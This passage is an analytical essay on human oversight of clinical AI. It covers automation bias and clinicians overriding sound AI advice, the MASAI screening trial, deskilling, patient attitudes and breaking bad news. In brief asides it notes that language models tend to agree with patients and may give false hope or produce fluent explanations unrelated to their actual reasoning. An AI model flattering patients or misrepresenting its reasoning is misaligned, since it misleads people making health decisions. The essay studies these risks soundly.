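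### Giving up a right answer

A doctor who forms a view before seeing a machine's answer may still change it afterward. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a program that uses a language model and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician did worse with CORA's help.

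The published counts allow a finer breakdown of the 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong 92 times, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those cases, so c was about a third. In 44 cases the physician hadn't known the answer either. In the remaining 17 the physician had the right answer and gave it up.

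Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and some questions may have been more confusing than others. Still, hospitals might well add citations as a safeguard, and a citation that only seems relevant could make a wrong answer harder to reject.

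*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong anchoring (the pull of the first answer a person sees) can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. The higher figures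 partly reflect help from correct suggestions, so the gap overstates how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy compared with no suggestion at all.

A hospital can't tell whether its doctors catch the software's errors if it records only how often the two agree, a measure used in Utah's trials of AI prescribing. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, a careful reviewer and one who approves everything will have almost the same agreement rate.

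### Overriding a machine that is right

The table also shows that in the 644 decisions where CORA was right, the physicians still finished with the wrong answer in 67, mostly because they kept their own first answer. If every wrong answer did equal harm and review took no time, requiring physician approval would be worthwhile only if physicians caught more errors than the number of right answers they rejected. Here they caught 31 errors and rejected 67 right answers. Accepting every answer from CORA would have been correct 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent when the physicians decided.

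This result is a problem for defenders of required approval, but exam questions suit a language model, and the physicians had no patient to examine. Answering questions may also encourage people to defend their own choice more than checking an order would. Still, the result shows that an average improvement over unaided doctors is not evidence that the doctors improved on the machine.

Clinicians ignored good advice even more often in Kenya. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes the tool's traffic-light display, in which green requires no action, yellow gives advice and red requires the clinician to review the decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial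 of the tool with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma.

An expert panel examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of cases, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent and partly in another 57.3 percent. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4 percent of cases. At most 82 outputs were rated less than mostly safe and appropriate, so most of the unjustified responses must have involved sound advice that clinicians didn't fully act on.

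This may help explain why better notes and diagnoses didn't lead to a significant fall in treatment failure. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect. Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

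Doctors can therefore trust a machine too much in one setting and too little in another. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce the number of right answers CORA's users gave up (17) and probably increase the number of right answers they rejected (67). Fear of blame could make reviewers more sceptical or less.

### Doctors, machines and the two together

The best-known comparison of doctors and machines is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (*Science*, 2026). They tested OpenAI's o1 models, which newer ones have since replaced, on published cases and on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On arrival, when least was known about the patients, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1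 percent of cases, against 55.3 and 50.0 percent for two attending physicians. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6 percent and the physicians at 78.9 and 69.7 percent.

Brodeur and colleagues compared o1's scores with those from earlier trials in which some doctors could use GPT-4, an older model. They didn't test doctors working with o1. The table gives median scores out of 100.

| | Five cases on managing patients | Six diagnostic cases |
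| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors with usual references | 34 | 74 |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41 | 76 |
| GPT-4 alone | 42 | 92 |
| o1-preview alone | 89 | 97 |

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone on the management cases. He suggested that they might be deferring to it unconsciously. Similar medians don't establish this, since doctors who thought independently and accepted some good suggestions could have reached the same score. On the diagnostic cases, the more obvious problem was that doctors neglected GPT-4's suggestions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 alone scored 92, but doctors who could use it scored only two points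 higher than those who couldn't, which was not a significant difference.

Neither set of trials had doctors approve a decision that a machine had already made, so both are indirect evidence about review. Graders also gave points for written reasoning, which may have favoured a model that writes everything down over a doctor in a hurry. Xing also points out that Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse which patients o1 got wrong, an omission that matters more for oversight. If doctors tend to fail on the same patients, they can catch few of o1's errors. But if o1 mostly fails on patients whom doctors diagnose well, perhaps those with unusual symptoms, a doctor who is less accurate overall could still be a valuable reviewer.

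The 2024 meta-analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cited against human review has a similar limit. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, writing in Nature Human Behaviour, also found that people and AI together tended to beat either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI. Many of the tasks were not medical, and the experiments predate current models. The paper gives reason to doubt that adding a weaker reviewer to a stronger machine helps, but a hospital would have to find out for each task whether the clinician or the machine is better.

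### Reading the riskiest mammograms twice

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence for a different approach, in which software is used to set how much human attention each case receives. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to that arrangement or to one in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

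The risk of cutting back is that the remaining reader misses more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) therefore presents the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

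The 12 percent reduction described in headlines amounts to roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial achieved its purpose of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than two readers. The evidence for other gains is stronger. AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the rate of false positives was no higher.

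MASAI shows that a hospital can remove the second human check from most cases without a measurable rise in missed cancers, if the risk score is good enough. It doesn't show that software can clear low-risk women by itself, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial used version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A different program, or a later version that scored women differently, would need its own test.

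Screening is also unusually easy to audit, because missed cancers eventually appear. A patient who takes the wrong statin dose may never have an event that a hospital could trace to the prescription. Anyone copying MASAI for drug orders would have to build another way to find the errors reviewers missed.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer may catch fewer of a machine's errors after several years of relying on it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern about AI Consult and cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent in the months afterwards.

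It would be alarming if these experienced doctors had lost skill within months. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the fall. The study also concerns doctors who used AI while searching for adenomas, and nobody has shown that checking a machine's finished decisions has the same effect.

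If doctors lose skill by relying on AI, requiring them to approve its decisions could gradually make their review less effective. Doctors learn to judge cases independently by making decisions themselves, and those who only approve decisions get less of that practice. Hospitals could have reviewers handle some cases without AI, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline in their skills, though the benefit is untested.

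### What a better design could recover

The CORA results help separate the limits of reviewers from the faults of a particular review process. In 44 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician's own answer was wrong too. A clearer screen wouldn't have supplied the missing knowledge, although a specialist or another test might have. In the 17 cases where physicians abandoned a right answer, they had known enough to catch the error, but the presentation of CORA's advice led them to change their answer. A better design could have prevented up to 17 of these reversals and raised c from about a third to about a half.

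*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a similar split. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63 percent of the time on their own and 53 percent after seeing its answer. The bad advice accounts for the ten-point drop, but clinicians were wrong in 37 percent of these cases even without seeing it.

In that experiment, accuracy rose back to 62 percent when the software withheld its answer in cases where it was unsure, but clinicians also missed more patients who had the condition. They may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital that uses this design for dangerous diseases should therefore make clear that no answer means "examine this patient yourself".

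A randomised trial gives some support to showing clinicians how uncertain the advice is in each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with access to advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a coloured light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, with the ratings supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial is small and can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights. The lights also depend on the other models not making the same mistake as ChatGPT, and those models can probably detect planted errors more easily than errors that all such models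 tend to make.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking doctors to form a view before they see the machine's reduces anchoring. CORA's users formed their own view first and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, who let some doctors see the AI's opinion first and others only after giving their own. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. The doctor also has to keep the first view out of the conversation with the model, because *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that the model may otherwise repeat it. Even if recording a first answer doesn't improve decisions, it gives the hospital the data to work out c and o, as the CORA table does.

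The evidence for caseload limits is only indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* links time pressure to greater reliance on AI, but these experiments don't compare, for example, reviewers who handle 20 orders an hour with reviewers who handle 60. A hospital would have to choose its first limit by judgment and adjust it as it measured performance. MASAI suggests that hospitals could make room for slower reviewing without hiring more people by spending less time on the cases least likely to contain an error.

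Hospitals could also plant known errors in the review queue and withdraw them before they reach a patient, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The Pakistani trial shows that planted errors can expose weak reviewing, but it didn't test whether encountering them regularly keeps doctors alert. If the true catch rate, c, is near a half, about 100 planted errors would estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and 20 would estimate it to within about 22. The hospital would also have to mix in orders it knows to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

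## Reasons for a human that do not depend on accuracy

If a program chose treatments more accurately than any doctor, and doctors who reviewed its choices introduced more errors than they corrected, the rule for review would favour leaving the doctor out. Many people would still object. They might say that the program lacks information about what the patient wants, that nobody can explain its choice to the patient, or that a sick person needs somebody who cares what happens to them. Improving the program's accuracy would not answer these objections. But they support giving the clinician different jobs, only one of which is approving each decision.

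### Values hidden in a ranking

IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by survival and sorted them into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects that such a ranking already contains a judgment about what matters. If it favours survival for everyone, part of the treatment choice is made before the patient has expressed any preference.

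McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, even if the list is only advice that the doctor and patient can discuss afterwards. In her view, discussing those values in reaction to a finished list diminishes the patient's role. The experiments on anchoring lend her some support, because some physicians gave up right answers after seeing CORA's wrong ones. A frightened patient looking at a green box may find it even harder to disagree. But those physicians were answering questions of fact, and people may hold on to their preferences more firmly.

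Diagnosis involves values too. A program that reads scans typically calculates the probability that a spot is cancer and recommends follow-up if the probability exceeds a threshold. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and co-authors, who point out that programmers often set this threshold and that the doctor may see only the recommendation. Let p be the probability of cancer, m the harm of missing it and f the harm of a needless procedure. Follow-up is worthwhile when

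**p × m > (1 − p) × f, or equivalently p > f / (f + m)**

By this formula, the article's example threshold of 80 percent suits only a patient who considers a needless procedure four times as bad as a missed cancer. That might describe a frail 90-year-old with a slow-growing tumour. A patient who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless procedure should have follow-up whenever the probability of cancer is above 10 percent. A program could therefore send the wrong people for biopsies even if all its probabilities were correct.

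Creel and her co-authors want patients to fill in a short questionnaire before the scan about how they weigh the two mistakes. Software could then use the answers to set a personal threshold, or it could give the doctor the probability and let the doctor set the threshold with those answers in mind. They recommend the second option. Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University also rejected arrangements that left the doctor out.

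But if the questionnaire captures what the patient wants, software that uses the answers already meets the objection about values. The doctor would then add only clinical judgment, which a more accurate program wouldn't need. Clinicians also often fail to ask patients what they want. McDougall cites research by Couët and colleagues, who found that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients and even fewer adjust care to patients' preferences. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would take each patient's priorities into account and could prompt doctors to discuss them. She objects to programs that impose one set of values, and a better program could avoid doing that.

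A stronger reason to involve a human is that patients often don't have settled preferences for a questionnaire to record. The woman with the breast lump might say she wants to avoid a large operation, then change her mind once she understands what weeks of radiotherapy involve. She may need a conversation in which someone questions her first reaction. A language model can talk with her at length without hurrying her, but because models tend to agree with people, it might simply restate that reaction more fluently. A surgeon may instead steer her towards surgery. Trials could compare how well each helps patients reach a choice they still endorse months later. If the patient's values should guide the decision, she needs a proper chance to work out what she wants and must have the last word, but it is still an open question who should help her.

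### Reasons the doctor can give

The American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients a right to ask their physician about their health and recommended treatment and to get an answer. Some AI makes answering difficult. A deep-learning system is called a black box because it may combine so many features of a patient's record that even its designers can't say why it reached a particular result.

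The argument against relying on even reliable black boxes in ordinary practice starts from doctors' duty to provide care that works and that respects patients' dignity and autonomy. On this view, doctors can fulfill that duty only if they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. They can't explain a recommendation they took from a black box, and the system can't supply an explanation either.

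The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and part of the case for that premise is practical. A patient who doubts an upsetting diagnosis may refuse a treatment that would have helped, unless someone can show how the evidence led to the diagnosis. A patient who feels dreadful halfway through chemotherapy needs a better reason to continue than "the computer recommended it." A patient choosing between two drugs also can't weigh them against her own priorities if nobody can say why one of them is an option.

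The argument allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box like a spellchecker, to point out something the doctor missed and can then confirm independently. A doctor may also use one for a patient in a desperate situation, when ordinary diagnosis or treatment has failed and there is little to lose by giving up an explanation. That patient would have to give informed consent, under conditions like those for experimental therapies.

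Under the spellchecker exception, a doctor would have to ignore machine findings they can't confirm unless the patient were already desperate. If the machine really is more accurate, this could sacrifice much of its advantage, which may lie in those findings. The argument also doesn't justify routine sign-off, because a doctor who approves a result without understanding it leaves the patient with no more explanation than the machine did.

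Critics usually reply that doctors have always used treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium steadies mood. Defenders answer that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which patients took part in the trials, how many improved, and which facts about this patient make the drug suitable. A doctor who relies on a black box doesn't know which facts about the patient led to its recommendation.

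That difference is real, but a trial of the program could narrow it. If patients treated on the program's advice lived longer than others, and they resembled the doctor's own patient, the doctor could tell her so. She would then have roughly the kind of reason she gets for lithium, though she still wouldn't know why the program chose this drug for her. If the program recommends a familiar drug, the doctor can also explain its effects, risks and alternatives, regardless of how the program arrived at it.

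Human doctors may also explain less than patients suppose. An experienced doctor's hunch about a scan may be nearly as opaque as a software score. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand and partly because people think they understand how doctors decide better than they do.

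Language models complicate the argument because they will produce an explanation for any answer. A fluent explanation may bear little relation to how the model reached its answer, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations did. The patient needs a reason she can test by asking further questions, and someone who can change the plan if the answers are bad. A clinician is currently the obvious person to provide both, partly because a clinician is accountable for the answer. But when a patient's tablets go from 5 to 10 milligrams because her blood pressure is high, that is the reason, and a program with fixed rules can give it to her accurately.

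### Care and the power to change the plan

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, argue that machines can't care about patients, and ask what care looks like when clinicians deal with data as much as with people. They reason that part of what sick people want from medicine is for another person to recognise how illness has disrupted their lives. That takes someone who can be concerned about them and who understands what it is to be frightened or to face death. Software can only imitate concern, so a health service that handed its work to software would lose something of value even if it cured more people.

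The loss may be worth accepting. Sparrow and Hatherley concede that patients might choose an effective but impersonal treatment over a kinder one that works less well, and it is hard to blame them. Their argument is strongest when patients can have both the more effective treatment and human company, which is often the case.

A patient's need to have another person recognise her situation supports human presence more than human choice of treatment. Software could choose a cancer patient's drugs and doses while a nurse sat with her as she took in her diagnosis, helped her through the infusions, and noticed that she had stopped eating. The patient would still have someone who recognised her situation. Pathologists already work in a similar way, since they decide whether a lump is cancer and usually never meet the patient. Few people would say that this leaves the patient uncared for, provided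 that someone else is looking after her.

Presence and choice can't be completely separated. If the woman tells the nurse that she can't face another infusion before her daughter's wedding, and the nurse can only sympathise, the recognition means little. Someone who cares for a patient needs enough authority to pause the treatment or reopen the decision when the patient's circumstances call for it. This is a narrower power than approving every order. It also directs the clinician's attention to matters on which the machine is likely to have the least information, such as the wedding, which isn't in the record.

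Medical AI may not free clinicians to spend more time with patients, though its enthusiasts often say it will. Sparrow and Hatherley raise the economics of this promise. A hospital that saves an hour of a doctor's time can use it for longer conversations, but it can also book more patients or employ fewer doctors. If human presence is the reason for keeping clinicians, hospitals need to schedule and fund it directly. Requiring a doctor to click through orders in another room would take the same time without providing that care.

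### What patients say

People with cancer have more at stake in these arguments than most survey respondents. *Patients' Attitudes and Beliefs Toward Artificial Intelligence Use in Cancer Care* (Mao, 2026) reports a survey of 330 cancer patients at clinics affiliated with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York between September and December 2024. Nearly three-quarters were receiving treatment at the time. The respondents rated their comfort with AI at eight points of care.

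| Use of AI | Patients comfortable with it |
| --- | --- |
| Screening | 80.2% |
| Exercise advice | 78.2% |
| Diet advice | 74.8% |
| Advice on herbs and supplements | 72.4% |
| Diagnosis | 70.4% |
| Managing symptoms | 67.5% |
| Planning treatment | 64.8% |
| Prognosis | 61.5% |

Patients were least comfortable with AI in treatment planning and prognosis, where values and recognition matter most, but a clear majority was comfortable even with these uses. About half of the patients had some concern about AI in their care. Because 49.1 percent worried about losing human interaction with doctors and 47.9 percent worried about medical errors, better accuracy would address only part of their concern.

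These figures are weak evidence about autonomous systems, because the survey mainly concerned AI that assists doctors. The patients were also unusually well educated, as 77 percent had at least a college degree, and they answered on a researcher's iPad while waiting for care. Mao acknowledges that this may have made their answers more favourable.

*Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses 2024 data from a much larger survey, a nationally representative panel of 10,035 US adults. Only 15.1 percent would trust AI to give a health diagnosis as much as or more than a human expert. The other 85 percent includes people who answered "not sure" as well as those who trusted AI less. The two surveys are compatible, because this one asked respondents to compare AI with an expert, and a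 patient can be comfortable with a doctor using AI and still trust the doctor more.

Sobolev and Sleboda also had answers from 713 panel members who had read about a program that finds precancerous changes in images of the cervix. On a scale from 1 to 5, the panel members' average ratings were 3.71 for the program's potential to help humanity, 3.32 for excitement, 3.18 for trust, 3.08 for their own understanding and 2.54 for fear. Sobolev and Sleboda take the contrast with the 15.1 percent as support for AI that informs doctors without replacing them. The ratings can't show this, because the vignette never mentioned a doctor. It also described the program as accurate and said it could "revolutionize" screening, so people may simply have liked the idea of a good test.

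Many respondents also know little about the clinical AI they are asked to judge. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey in a safety-net health system, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Of those surveyed, 84 percent knew of commercial uses of AI, but only 43 percent had heard of its use in diagnosis. The response rate was 5 percent, so awareness among the other patients could be quite different. Familiarity seems to go with acceptance. In Mao's survey, 30 percent of weekly AI users were concerned about its use in their care, compared with 54 percent of those who used it less. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so this doesn't establish that using AI would make others more accepting of it.

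### The belief that a machine will miss what is unusual about you

In the experiments reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one and would pay less for it. The researchers attributed this reluctance mainly to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that a machine is less able than a person to take account of one's own characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were considering care for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

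This finding is weaker support for keeping a human in the loop than it first appears. A patient who thinks a machine will overlook what is unusual about her is worried about its accuracy, and she would be mistaken if the machine were more accurate for patients like her. She could still be right that it would overlook her values, as Watson did. The effect of the word "personalised" is also troubling, because a company could use the word to remove patients' resistance without making its software fit them any better.

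Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and surgery to implant a pacemaker. Participants used a 7-point scale on which ratings above 4 meant a preference for the second provider. When that provider was an AI slightly better than the human, the average ratings were 4.64, 4.75 and 5.25. When it was much better, they were 5.97, 5.54 and 5.48. People liked a superior AI less than a superior human, but on average they still preferred it to an inferior human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had claimed only that people resist AI when other things are equal. On that reading, the two sides largely agree that people are reluctant to use AI but that enough extra accuracy can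 outweigh their reluctance.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The researchers randomly varied features such as the AI's performance and whether a clinician was present. A clinician's presence made respondents 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval made them 11.1 points more likely.

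Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised the chance of being chosen by 19.1 points, and one better than a specialist raised it by 32.5. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* concludes that accuracy outweighed everything else. This holds only across the whole range, which starts from an AI that few clinics should be using. Improving the AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 added by having a clinician present. On these averages, people would tend to choose a clinician with an AI as good as a general practitioner over a better-than-specialist AI alone. Bracic and colleagues warn that averages can mislead about particular combinations. People may also choose differently when they fear a tumour than when they have a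 rash.

The experiment doesn't show why respondents wanted the clinician. Some may have wanted company or an explanation, and others a check on the machine. The clinician was described only as "present during the visit", which is closer to the human presence in the argument from recognition than to approval of the diagnosis.

### What patients do

Many people who say they trust doctors more than AI also consult chatbots. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 110 men on active surveillance for prostate cancer, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. About two-thirds had used AI for health purposes at least once. On a 10-point scale, the men's median trust was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare.

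The men were then asked to imagine that they were eligible for both treatment and surveillance, and that an AI recommended one of them. Only five flatly rejected a recommendation for treatment, but nobody would accept it without further checking. If the AI recommended continuing surveillance, three would accept that without checking. Most men wanted to consider the advice and then consult a doctor or do their own research. Using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that a patient would be content without a doctor. Most of the men read a newsletter about surveillance, and only about 5.5 percent of its subscribers replied, so they probably take more interest in their care than most patients.

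The men clearly trusted urologists more than AI, but the typical man gave radiologists and pathologists the same rating as AI trained to do their jobs. Chai and colleagues suggest that this is because patients have a long relationship with their urologist and rarely meet radiologists or pathologists. If so, patients may care more about having a human discuss the biopsy with them than about having a human read it.

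Patients can also like what a machine writes and still prefer that a person had written it. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) describes a survey by Cavalier and colleagues in which adults mildly preferred AI-written messages to human ones but were more satisfied when told that a human had written the message. Halsey (2025), in *Clinicians Who Tout Use of AI Risk Undermining Patient Trust, Study Finds*, reports that potential patients rated physicians who advertised using AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even when the AI only did administrative work. This gives clinics a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and patients who want a human won't know to ask for one if they believe a human is already doing the work.

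Human attention isn't always welcome either. A man who is ashamed of how much he drinks might type the true number into a program and give his doctor a smaller one. For him, the absence of anyone who could think less of him would be an advantage, and a rule that put a clinician in every conversation could make his care worse. (Surveys about how bad news should arrive raise different considerations.)

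### A right, a default or an option

A preference for a human could lead to any of three policies. If seeing a clinician is an option, patients may ask for one but might have to wait or pay. If it is the default, they see one unless they decline. If it is a right, somebody has a duty to provide a clinician to every patient who wants one, even when this is expensive.

The survey evidence is too weak to support a general right to have a human make the decision. People are less reluctant when the machine performs better, and some of their reluctance rests on beliefs about accuracy that may be false. Hospitals already treat many sincere preferences, such as a wish for a particular surgeon, as requests that they will meet if they can. The philosophical arguments do support some narrower rights. A patient can reasonably claim a right to refuse what the machine proposes, to have her priorities count,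 and to get an answer when she asks why. The right to human review in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* would help protect these rights, since a patient who can't get a sensible answer from the software needs a person to ask.

Whether a clinic makes a human appointment a right, a default or an option makes a large difference to clinicians' time. Imagine a clinic that has 100 clinician hours a week, half-hour appointments and 300 patients a week who each need a decision. It can offer 200 appointments. If every patient claims a right to one, the queue grows by 100 people a week. If appointments are the default, the clinic can meet demand if a third of patients decline. If appointments are an option and one patient in ten takes it, they use 15 hours, which leaves 85 for patients who need a clinician for medical reasons. Many patients have no strong view and will accept whatever the clinic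 offers first, so a default will use more time than an option even when patients' preferences are the same.

Nicholson Price, a law professor and co-author of the rash experiment, warned in the University of Michigan's article that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will have the time or skill to oversee each encounter, or even be available. When too few clinicians are available, giving patients a right to a human makes other patients wait longer. Charging those who want a clinician would shorten the queue, but people with little money would then get the machine however much they wanted a person. A discount for choosing the machine would have the same effect.

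If the machine is more accurate, a patient who insists on a human decision also accepts some risk to her own health. Competent adults may refuse treatment altogether, so they may presumably choose a slightly worse decision-maker. That choice is harder to defend when a parent makes it for a child, because the child bears the risk of a decision that reassures the parent.

A conversation with a clinician makes most sense as the default when the illness is serious and the patient is still working out what matters most to them. An hour with a surgeon or nurse costs little compared with a breast operation and the treatment that follows, so whoever pays for the operation can reasonably pay for the hour. For a change to blood-pressure tablets, the option of a conversation is probably enough, as long as the telephone number on the screen reaches a person.

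## Telling a patient about a serious diagnosis

The pathologist who examines a woman's biopsy knows that she has breast cancer before she does. She finds out when someone tells her or when she opens a report, perhaps days later. Diagnosing the cancer and telling her about it take different abilities, so a program that read slides more accurately would be no better at telling her. The pathologist or program has to classify the tissue correctly, while whoever tells her has to find out what she already suspects, choose words she can follow, and notice when she has stopped taking anything in.

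The tests for sorting decisions also give different results for diagnosing cancer and telling the patient about it. A second pathologist can correct a mistaken reading before treatment starts, but nobody can redo the moment when the patient first learns that she has cancer. If she wrongly believes that a curable cancer will kill her within months, a surgeon sitting opposite her has a good chance of noticing and correcting the mistake, while a system that has only sent her a document cannot notice it.

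Doctors used to avoid telling patients about a serious diagnosis. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) cites surveys from 1950 to 1970 in which most physicians thought it inhumane to tell patients they had cancer. In an American survey published in 1982, 96 percent of people said they would want to know. Since then, the debate has mostly been about how to tell patients.

### The six steps of SPIKES

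SPIKES is a protocol for giving bad news to cancer patients. The letters stand for setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotion and strategy.

Setting means finding a private room, sitting down, silencing the pager and letting the patient choose who else is there. Software can do much of the arranging, such as booking the appointment, asking the patient whom she wants with her, and sending nothing while she is at work. But once a result is on her phone, she may open it anywhere, even in a supermarket queue. Some patients would rather read bad news at home than cry in front of a surgeon.

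Next, the doctor asks how the patient perceives her illness before telling her anything. Baile and colleagues suggest asking, "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" The answer matters because the same finding can shock one patient and confirm another's fears. In their example, a woman who expected a muscle strain learns that her back pain is a recurrence of breast cancer. A language model could ask the question and follow up on a typed reply. But if the patient answers "I'm sure it's nothing," a doctor might hear in her voice whether she is confident or pleading to go slowly, and the model would have more trouble telling.

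The invitation step establishes how much the patient wants to know, and Baile and colleagues advise raising it when ordering the test. Software might do this more reliably than a busy clinic, because it could ask every patient and store the answer. But patients may avoid information more as their illness gets worse, so what a woman chose before a routine scan may not be what she wants when a later scan finds that the cancer has spread. Software could ask again just before showing the result, but if it asked only before bad results, patients would soon learn that the question meant bad news.

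The doctor then warns the patient that bad news is coming, gives her the facts in plain words and small pieces, and checks that she has understood each one. Doctors write pathology reports for other doctors, so the reports include none of this. A language model could change "metastasized" to "spread" and explain it as many times as she liked, though its mistakes might sound as fluent as its correct explanations. People dread giving bad news, and Baile and colleagues warn that uncomfortable doctors may avoid discussing a poor prognosis or sound more hopeful than they should. A language model doesn't have this dread, but its tendency to agree might lead it to give false hope to a patient who pressed for it.

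When Baile and colleagues polled people at a 1998 cancer conference, 52 percent said the emotion step was the hardest of the six. The doctor watches for a reaction, works out what the patient is feeling and why, and says something that connects the feeling to its cause. In the paper's example, a patient cries on hearing that chemotherapy isn't working. The doctor moves his chair closer, offers a tissue, pauses, and says that he wishes the news were better. Software can produce that last sentence, but a text program can't tell whether a patient who stops replying is in shock or has just put the phone down. If Sparrow and Hatherley are right about what sick people want, the sentence also means less coming from a program that has no wishes.

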